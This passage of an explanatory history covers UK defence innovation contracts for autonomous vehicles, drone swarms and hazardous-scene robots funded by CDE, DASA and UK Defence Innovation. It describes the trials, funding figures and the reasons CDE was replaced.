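| Createc | Live Maps: Air | £93,296 | LiveFUSE, navigation for small drones in towns | £399,342 |
| Polaris Consulting | Route planning for surface vessels | £80,750 | Ant colony route planning for surface vessels | £398,817 |
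| Leonardo (formerly Selex ES) | Summaries of sensor data in words | £89,256 | MATISSE, for surveillance with many sensors and open sources | £398,817 |
| CountingLab | Trustworthiness of social media messages | £95,500 | Separating fact from fiction on social media | £392,550 |
| Horiba Mira | Vehicle position from deep learning | £112,282 | Vehicle position and perception from deep learning | £365,801 |

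The values for Polaris and Leonardo are identical to the pound. Unrelated research projects rarely cost exactly the same, so one figure may be a copying error, which would make the total wrong too.

A final phase followed in November 2018, after DASA had replaced CDE. The Ministry of Defence's *Millions awarded to defence firms leading fight for modern battlefield* named four winners from across the Innovation Challenge: Horiba Mira, Polaris, QinetiQ for its laser radar and Close Air Solutions for a training system. The ministry offered over £4 million and industry £6 million. (The same announcement dates the challenge to 2012, which conflicts with the ministry's own earlier notices.)

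Vehicle projects did better than data projects at each stage. By the grouping above, four of the 11 vehicle projects reached phase 2 and two reached the final phase. Two of the 13 data projects reached phase 2 and none went further.

### Finding a position with a camera

Oxbotica, which spun out of Oxford University in 2014, and the automotive engineering firm Horiba Mira both wanted to replace GPS with cameras. Their systems differed in the information a vehicle needed before it set off.

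In Oxbotica's method, experience-based localisation, the system records the view from a stereo camera the first time a vehicle drives a route. A stereo camera has two lenses a known distance apart, so it can judge depth. DASA's *Experience Based Localisation* (2019) calls the recording an "experience". On the next drive, the system looks for stored images that match the current view and works out its position from them. When darkness, snow or summer leaves make a familiar place look different, the system adds the new view to its map as another experience of the same place.

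The map becomes more reliable as it grows but takes longer to search, and a moving vehicle needs a match quickly. The software therefore ranks the stored images and tries the most promising ones first.

In phase 1, Oxbotica compared its camera system with a laser system over thousands of miles of driving. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Experience-based localisation* (2016) reports that the company found the camera "far superior" to both laser and GPS, but gives no error figures. For phase 2, Oxbotica built an off-road vehicle, and in 2017 it demonstrated autonomous driving on and off road with low-cost stereo cameras. DASA reported that the vehicle could also drive itself in places it had never mapped. Stored images alone could not guide it there, so it must have had another way to steer, perhaps by estimating its movement from one frame to the next.

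Innovate UK, the civilian national innovation agency, later proposed conditional grants of £1,255,089 to Oxbotica and £261,946 to QinetiQ for a project with the same title as the phase-2 contract, according to its *Results of Competition* (2018). No published result of that project has been found.

Horiba Mira's system, later named ATLAS, works more like a person reading a map. A neural network recognises landmarks in camera images, and the software compares them with a digital map. One landmark is seldom enough to identify the position, since many places have a building beside a road. UST Media reported that the software therefore uses a probabilistic filter to weigh many possible positions against the landmarks seen so far, until one is clearly the most likely.

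ATLAS has an advantage over experience-based localisation in unfamiliar territory because the vehicle does not need to have driven the route before. It still needs a map, and presumably works less well where there are few landmarks to recognise.

In the phase-1 test, a Land Rover Defender drove unassisted laps of Horiba Mira's off-road proving ground without satellite navigation, using only passive imaging sensors (Centre for Defence Enterprise, *Unmanned ground vehicle localisation without GNSS*, 2016). The company knew this course well, and it planned trials elsewhere during 2017. In the final phase, the ministry awarded it £845,000, which the company had to match, for two more years of work managed by DE&S.

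ATLAS has since been through several trials with the ministry and the British Army, according to UST Media. The hardest was probably at the Cultana range in the Australian outback, where the vehicle had to cope with real jamming during an exercise under AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, the UK and the US. Horiba Mira now sells ATLAS as a product. Dstl also bought three of the company's VIKING ground vehicles, which can navigate without GPS, in a £2.3 million contract reported by Machinery Market. They were for resupply trials, so the purchase is not evidence that soldiers use ATLAS in operations.

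### Planning a route with simulated ants

Polaris, a small Hampshire consultancy, wanted unmanned boats to choose their own routes. The shortest route may cross a shipping lane or shallow water, so the software had to weigh distance against risk. The company used ant colony optimisation, a method modelled on how ants find food.

Ants leave a scent called pheromone as they walk. Ants on a short path come back sooner and lay more of it, which attracts other ants, who add more. In the computer version, thousands of simulated ants explore a map, choosing each step partly at random. Good routes collect more pheromone, and some of it evaporates after each round so that the search does not get stuck on a route found early by luck.

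In a simple form of the method, the probability that an ant chooses a route is proportional to the pheromone on it (τ) times its desirability (η). With two routes:

P₁ = τ₁η₁ / (τ₁η₁ + τ₂η₂)

Suppose two routes have the same amount of pheromone and risk scores of 2 and 4. If desirability is 1 divided by the risk score, the values are 1/2 and 1/4, and the ants choose the safer route with probability 2/3. If the safer route later has twice as much pheromone as the other, that probability rises to 4/5. This example illustrates the general method, not Polaris's code, which the company has not published.

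John Shimell, Polaris's head of technology, explained the final step more simply to Naval Technology. If 10,000 simulated ants reach the goal, the software has 10,000 workable routes. It then compares the time, fuel and risk of each and picks the best.

In phase 1 the software guided a simulated boat out of Portsmouth Harbour and into the Solent, past buoys and two other boats, according to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Mimicking ants to develop capability of autonomous vehicles* (2016). Polaris planned to put an improved version on a real vessel, ASV's C-Worker 5, in phase 2. No report of that trial has been found, but in November 2018 the ministry awarded Polaris £1 million for a two-year demonstration of the system, by then called Ants on Deck. Polaris had to match the sum, and Thales provided most of Polaris's share. The boat was to leave harbour, survey an area for mines and return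 by itself. The Royal Navy was using minehunters for routine surveys of British ports, and an unmanned boat could free them for other tasks.

By 2020 another company, tpgroup, was leading what appears to be the same project with Thales, using its navigation software, Northstar. Unmanned Systems Technology's *ASV Sea Trials Program for tpgroup's Autonomous Navigation System* (2020) described the trials as the end of phase 3 of a ministry project announced in late 2018, which matches the Polaris award. It is unclear how tpgroup took over or how much of Polaris's code Northstar contained.

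Riviera Maritime Media's *Autonomous navigation passes milestone sea trials* reports that Northstar steered vessels for four weeks at Thales' centre in Plymouth, in open and congested water, without a collision or human intervention. It put the software at TRL 7, which normally means a prototype working in realistic conditions. The article, based on information from tpgroup, does not mention the mine survey. Northstar later became part of a £400,000 DASA-funded project on underwater vehicles in busy ports, led by the National Oceanography Centre.

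### Drones, rumours and sensor summaries

Createc, a Cumbrian company with 11 employees, wanted small drones to navigate by comparing what they saw with an existing map, and to correct the map as they flew. The comparison cut the drift in estimated position, relative to GPS, from 10–20% to 1–5%, according to the Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Live maps for unmanned air systems* (2016). If those percentages refer to distance flown, a drone would be 10 to 50 metres out after a kilometre instead of 100 to 200. Most of the accumulated error disappeared whenever the drone passed over a distinctive place. Createc developed the software with two existing aircraft, one of them the tiny Black Hornet.

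The name of Createc's phase-2 project, LiveFUSE, suggests that it merged with FUSE, Swarm Systems' phase-1 project. FUSE gave a small drone a stored 3D model of its surroundings, divided into cubes that each held data about that spot. The Centre for Defence Enterprise (CDE) reported in *A synthetic environment for autonomous systems* (2016) that Swarm Systems had said it would work with another CDE-funded project on flight without satellite navigation. If the two did combine, LiveFUSE was the kind of joint system that CDE had wanted from phase 2. No trial result has been found, but Createc later marketed Live Maps: Air for military drones and for flights in built-up areas.

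CountingLab, a spin-out from the University of Reading, tried to identify true reports on social media during riots, attacks and natural disasters. The title of its phase-1 project mentions a message's metadata, its language and how it spread as evidence. *Trustworthiness of information from big data sets* (2016), a Centre for Defence Enterprise case study, describes software meant to identify a rumour, follow it over time and estimate how much confidence it deserved. The case study does not report how often the software was right, and no result from the £392,550 second phase has been found.

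Leonardo's project started from linguistic summarisation, which turns a large set of measurements into a short statement, such as "most vehicles on this road slow down near the bridge". An analyst can read the statement much faster than the data, but may miss a vehicle that behaved differently. For phase 2, MATISSE extended the work to surveillance that combined several sensors with open-source intelligence.

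## Drone swarms, robots at hazardous scenes and the end of CDE, 2016 onward

On 22 September 2016, CDE briefed suppliers on two more competitions for unmanned systems, one on flying drones in swarms and the other on sending robots into places that might contain chemical or biological hazards. Six days earlier, the defence secretary had announced DASA, the body that would replace CDE. DASA inherited both competitions and continued to fund them, and both led to trials of working machines.

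### Many drones make light work

Military drones in 2016 usually needed at least one operator each, to fly the aircraft or closely manage its mission. In "Many drones make light work", CDE wanted one person to manage a whole swarm, which it defined as 10 to 20 or more aircraft working closely together on one task. It suggested tasks such as mapping an area, tracking vehicles and relaying communications, in towns and along coasts.

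In its full competition document, CDE asked for "more than 10" aircraft in one passage and more than 20 in another. Its *Competition summary* gave only the higher figure.

The first of three challenges was to design cheap, modular aircraft that troops could assemble from different suppliers' parts just before a mission. CDE expected to need at least two sizes, about 2 kg and 20 kg. It considered swarms worthwhile only if each aircraft cost very little, so bidders had to show how they would estimate the price of 10, 15 and 20 aircraft.

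The second challenge was to let one operator command the swarm. Nobody can steer 20 aircraft at once, so the operator has to set goals and leave much of the flying to software. CDE suggested dividing the swarm into squads, each with its own part of the mission, and asked for planning tools, displays and ways to combine the information the aircraft collected. It called this division of work between a person and software "human autonomy teaming".

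CDE also asked for ways to verify that a swarm would behave as intended. Testing every situation is impossible. If each of 20 aircraft can be searching, following, relaying, returning or broken, the swarm has 5²⁰ possible combinations, about 95 trillion, before testers consider the weather or each aircraft's position. CDE made the problem harder by inviting bidders to use "emergent behaviours", patterns that appear when many aircraft follow simple rules. Because nobody programs these patterns directly, testers have no written description to check the swarm against.

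The third challenge covered the technology a swarm would need, such as low-cost sensors, power sources, secure data storage and electronic jamming. CDE was particularly interested in "fractionation", in which several small aircraft each carry part of the equipment that one large aircraft would normally carry. The swarm can then lose an aircraft without losing the whole system, but the remaining aircraft have to stay in contact to work together.

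CDE offered £1 million for phase 1, with a limit of £100,000 per project, and expected most awards to be between £40,000 and £80,000. Up to £2 million more was available for phase 2. CDE refused to fund "purely generic" swarming algorithms and required winners to attend events where they could find partners for a joint system.

CDE made a mistake in the timetable by telling bidders that phase-2 projects could join an international trial in Cardigan Bay in September 2017 when it did not plan to place the phase-2 contracts until October.

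### From 140 proposals to one contract

Of more than 140 proposals, 13 won phase-1 contracts, a success rate of about 9%, compared with about 16% across CDE's history up to 2015. If the winners received the full £1 million, they averaged about £77,000 each.

Nine phase-2 contracts followed. A much larger share of projects continued than in the autonomy and big data competition, where only six of 24 went on to a second phase. DASA later described progress in phase 2 as "extremely encouraging", based on simulations, bench tests and live flights, but gave no figures.

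In late 2018 DASA offered £2.5 million for a third phase and opened it to newcomers, because the technology had advanced quickly since the first call. The first two phases had suited specialists with one good component. DASA now refused to fund partial systems and expected a lead company to assemble a team, so a specialist from phase 2 would probably have to join someone else's team to continue.

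DASA wanted a system at TRL 6 or 7 within 18 months. Its main requirements were:

- at least 10 fixed-wing aircraft, each under 20 kg, flying at the same time under a small team at one control station
- at least 120 minutes of continuous operation, with aircraft joining and leaving the swarm
- navigation without GPS
- new plans in real time when an aircraft failed
- a way for operators to change the swarm's behaviour without a deep understanding of code

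DASA chose fixed-wing aircraft mainly for their endurance and excluded weaponised ones. Dstl planned to disrupt the swarm with countermeasures during the trials, possibly targeting its GPS and communications. This disruption would make the test more realistic than a flying display.

A consortium of Plextek, IQHQ, Airbus and Durham University, led by Blue Bear Systems Research, won the whole £2.5 million. This was the accelerator's largest single contract at the time, according to the Defence and Security Accelerator's *£2.5-million injection for drone swarms*. Blue Bear had earlier won CDE money for an unmanned vessel, and Plextek and Durham had also held CDE contracts. It is unclear whether Blue Bear took part in the first two phases of the swarm competition, because no list of those winners has been found.

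### The swarm at RAF Spadeadam

The consortium flew 20 drones at RAF Spadeadam, a military range in Cumbria. Dstl's *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality* called this the UK's largest military-focused evaluation of a collaborating swarm. Jennings dates the exercise to January 2021 in *UK concludes 'Many Drones Make Light Work' with large scale demonstration*. DASA had awarded the 18-month contract in January 2019, so the flights were about six months late.

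| | Wanted in 2016 | Wanted in 2018 | Flown in January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | More than 10 or more than 20 | At least 10 fixed-wing | 20 fixed-wing |
| Operators | 1 | A small team, possibly 2 or 3 | 3 |
| Variety | At least 2 sizes of aircraft | A mix of sensors across the swarm | 5 aircraft types, 6 payload types |
| Continuous operation | No figure | At least 120 minutes | Not published |
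| Interference | A "contested environment" | Countermeasures run by Dstl | Not published |

The biggest departure from the original aim was that the swarm had three operators, or one for about every seven aircraft. DASA had already relaxed this requirement in 2018. Research in the earlier phases had suggested that one person could manage the aircraft while one or two others handled the sensors and information. If Blue Bear divided the work this way, one person may have commanded all 20 drones. Dstl reported only that the three operators managed the swarm while also analysing data from its payloads.

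The drones made more than 220 sorties in two weeks. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so all 20 could have flown together at most about 11 times. They also flew beyond the operators' line of sight, which DASA had listed as desirable but difficult under civil aviation rules.

DASA had told bidders to measure the system's speed and accuracy, so the ministry probably has results, but it has not published any. Nothing public shows how anyone verified the swarm's behaviour. The exercise is good evidence that a small team could keep a varied swarm in the air, but weak evidence of how well the swarm would find anything or cope with an enemy.

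Dstl expected the work to "inform and de-risk future choices" about swarms. In July 2021 the head of the Royal Air Force, Mike Wigston, said that trials so far had shown the potential of swarming drones and that the service was working to make them operational (Jennings, 2021). The air force could also draw on other swarm trials, including one by Leonardo in 2020, so this progress can be credited only partly to Blue Bear's flights. No order is known for the system flown at Spadeadam.

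RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues in its commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that current "swarms" are better described as one operator running several platforms, and that nobody has used true swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

### Robots at hazardous scenes

The second competition, "Autonomy in hazardous scene assessment", served both the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. Soldiers and emergency workers both had to enter places that might contain chemical or biological agents. They worked under time pressure, often in protective clothing that was physically and mentally tiring. Few specialists were available to cover a site as large as a stadium or several incidents at once.

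The Centre for Defence Enterprise raised its phase 1 funding from £1 million to £1.5 million before the competition closed on 10 November 2016. Individual projects could cost up to £100,000, the same limit as in the swarm competition. CDE planned to spend another £1 million on phase 2.

The Centre for Defence Enterprise divided the job into four tasks:

- survey the scene quickly, ideally starting within five minutes, to show whether there was a hazard in the air and help the commander set a cordon
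- refine that survey by looking for casualties and obstacles and building a digital picture of the scene
- map contaminated surfaces and safe routes on foot
- collect sealed samples and record where and when the machine took each one

CDE wanted a machine that could do much of the work by itself and that someone without expert training could use. It did not want robots that were only remotely controlled, because these keep the operator safe but still need the operator's skill and constant attention. It excluded swarms and the development of new sensors, so bidders had to concentrate on fitting existing sensors to autonomous machines.

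Eighteen projects shared £1.37 million in phase 1, an average of about £76,000 each. In October 2017 the Ministry of Defence's *Mini drones set to investigate hazardous scenes, announces Defence Secretary* listed four phase-2 winners and renamed the competition Minerva. Dstl's Project Minerva therefore directly continued the CDE competition. The four winners shared just over £1.6 million, well above the £1 million CDE had planned.

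The Ministry of Defence's *UK tests life-saving chemical detection robots and drones* describes how different their machines were. BMT Defence Services put gas sensors and mapping equipment on commercial drones, so that it could replace the aircraft as better ones came on the market. Horiba Mira built a ground robot that could climb stairs and used a neural network to recognise hazard signs. Loughborough University worked with Swarm Systems and Createc on a drone weighing less than 250 grams, with gas sensors and a thermal camera. Autonomous Devices and Pendar made Snake Eyes, a combined air and ground vehicle for confined spaces, which was small enough to go through a letter box and detected chemicals with a laser.

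All four teams included at least one company that had won money in the autonomy and big data competition. By then CDE and DASA had a group of experienced robotics suppliers who could move from one problem to another. That probably sped up the projects, though it did less for CDE's founding aim of bringing in firms new to defence.

Dstl tested the machines for two weeks at the Fire Service College in Gloucestershire. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2018) recorded newspaper coverage of the trials that September, six months after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. The attack made the work seem more urgent, but CDE had started the competition well before.

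The trials compared the machines' speed and accuracy with those of human teams from the armed forces, police and fire services. This was the right comparison, since a slow or unreliable robot might leave the commander worse informed. The ministry did not publish the scores. It also did not mention collecting samples in its descriptions of the four systems, although this was one of the four tasks that CDE had wanted phase 2 to show were achievable.

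### Merlin after Minerva

CDE had planned a third phase in which military and emergency units would try out prototypes. Horiba Mira's robot, by then called Merlin, went through something similar in Project Servitus, a follow-on Dstl programme.

Dstl gave Merlin an off-the-shelf chemical vapour sensor, mounted so that the robot could position it accurately near the ground. Merlin also received better software for recognising objects and searching an area, some of it based on work for the company's larger VIKING vehicle. In the trial, staff sprayed harmless substitute chemicals on the ground. Both the robot and a specialist team from 27 Squadron RAF Regiment searched for the chemicals and planned clean routes.

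Merlin searched areas of up to 10,000 square metres and worked for several hours at a time, according to ASDNews' *State-of-the-art Robot Seeks Out Chemical Agents* (2021), which reproduced a ministry release. The squadron's operators learned to command it from a tablet after basic training, so it seems to have met CDE's aim of a robot that did not need a dedicated expert. A spokesperson for the squadron called testing people against the robot "a good benchmark", but again no published results show which did better.

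In January 2021 Merlin was still a single prototype. Dstl's *Autonomy programme* lists it among the laboratory's successful trials. This confirms that the idea moved into a Dstl programme, but not that emergency crews ever received it. In separate work worth £1.5 million, Dstl hired Horiba Mira to fit chemical and radiological sensors to a VIKING vehicle, according to Defense Advancement's *Research into Use of Autonomous Vehicles for CBR Work*. The VIKING project had a similar purpose and the same supplier, but there is no clear evidence that it grew out of Minerva.

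### Why the ministry replaced CDE

Michael Fallon, the defence secretary, announced DASA on 16 September 2016 as part of the Defence Innovation Initiative, a wider plan to get new technology into use faster. The initiative included a fund of about £800 million over ten years, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Innovation Initiative information* (2017). The fund was for all of defence, not just DASA, but its average of about £80 million a year was about eight times what CDE had expected to handle in about 2012. The hazardous scene competition was a pilot for the initiative.

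CDE paused its enduring competition on 25 October so that the ministry could redesign it. CDE wrote in *CDE enduring challenge competition* that the new body, DASA, would "focus on exploiting novel solutions". DASA launched on 8 December and opened a replacement for the enduring competition the next month. It served government security departments as well as defence, so joint projects with the Home Office became a normal part of its work.

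Shortly before it ended, the Centre for Defence Enterprise (2016) counted 1,059 contracts in eight years. SMEs had won 43% of them, academia 28% and larger industry 29%. These figures support the claim that CDE had widened the supplier base, but they do not show how many ideas reached a user.

The ministry's new emphasis on exploitation suggests that it saw a weakness there, but no known parliamentary or audit report criticises CDE by name for stalled projects. The closest criticism came in April 2018, when the Defence Innovation External Advisory Panel (2018) described a "valley of death" in defence between good research and buying equipment for the front line. The panel also reported that suppliers most often asked the ministry to explain more clearly what it wanted.

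The panel was writing about defence as a whole, but CDE's way of working made the same problem likely. CDE paid for a proof of concept and depended on someone else in government to fund the rest, so a team could do everything CDE asked and still have no buyer. When CDE opened the hazardous scene competition, for example, it said that the work "isn't yet tied to a specific procurement route".

CDE had a reasonable defence. It was meant to take risks on early ideas, and its head had argued that the ministry also learned from failed projects. CDE had scored every bid on the likelihood of exploitation, so the gap was not simply an oversight. An office that placed contracts of about £60,000 could not make the army or navy set aside money for a finished product.

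The official response was to make exploitation more central to DASA's work. In the third phase of the swarm competition, for instance, DASA encouraged bidders to name the intended users, identify any existing purchasing programme and explain what work would remain after the contract. These details were optional. A better plan for reaching a buyer also did not guarantee that the buyer would have a budget, and even DASA's largest contract at the time ended with a demonstration.

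### UK Defence Innovation

The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) has since become part of a larger organisation, UK Defence Innovation (UKDI), and was describing itself this way by December 2025 in *Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025). UKDI belongs to the National Armaments Director Group, which develops, delivers and maintains the country's weapons and equipment, according to Defence Online. CDE was part of a research laboratory, so the new arrangement puts the people who fund early ideas closer to those who buy equipment. This should make it easier to cross the gap that the advisory panel described.

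In July 2026 UKDI opened a competition for Dstl much like an old CDE themed call. It offers £600,000 for early research on robotics and autonomous systems, with a limit of £60,000 per project, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Novel Autonomy and Robotics (Phase 1)*. The subjects include physical robotics, information handling, decision-making and survivability. UKDI expects to offer another £600,000 for phase 2, with a limit of £200,000 per project, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *UK Defence Innovation*.

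The phase-1 limit of £60,000 is £40,000 lower than in CDE's two 2016 competitions and about the same as CDE's average award, even before allowing for inflation. But projects last three months instead of CDE's six, so the maximum monthly funding is higher, at £20,000 compared with about £16,700.

UKDI is also asking for less mature ideas. Projects must start at TRL 1 or 2 and advance by at least one level, so some could finish at TRL 2, below the proof-of-concept stage that CDE normally funded. Bidders first submit a short outline, and only those UKDI invites write a full proposal. UKDI aimed to start the first contracts in November 2026.
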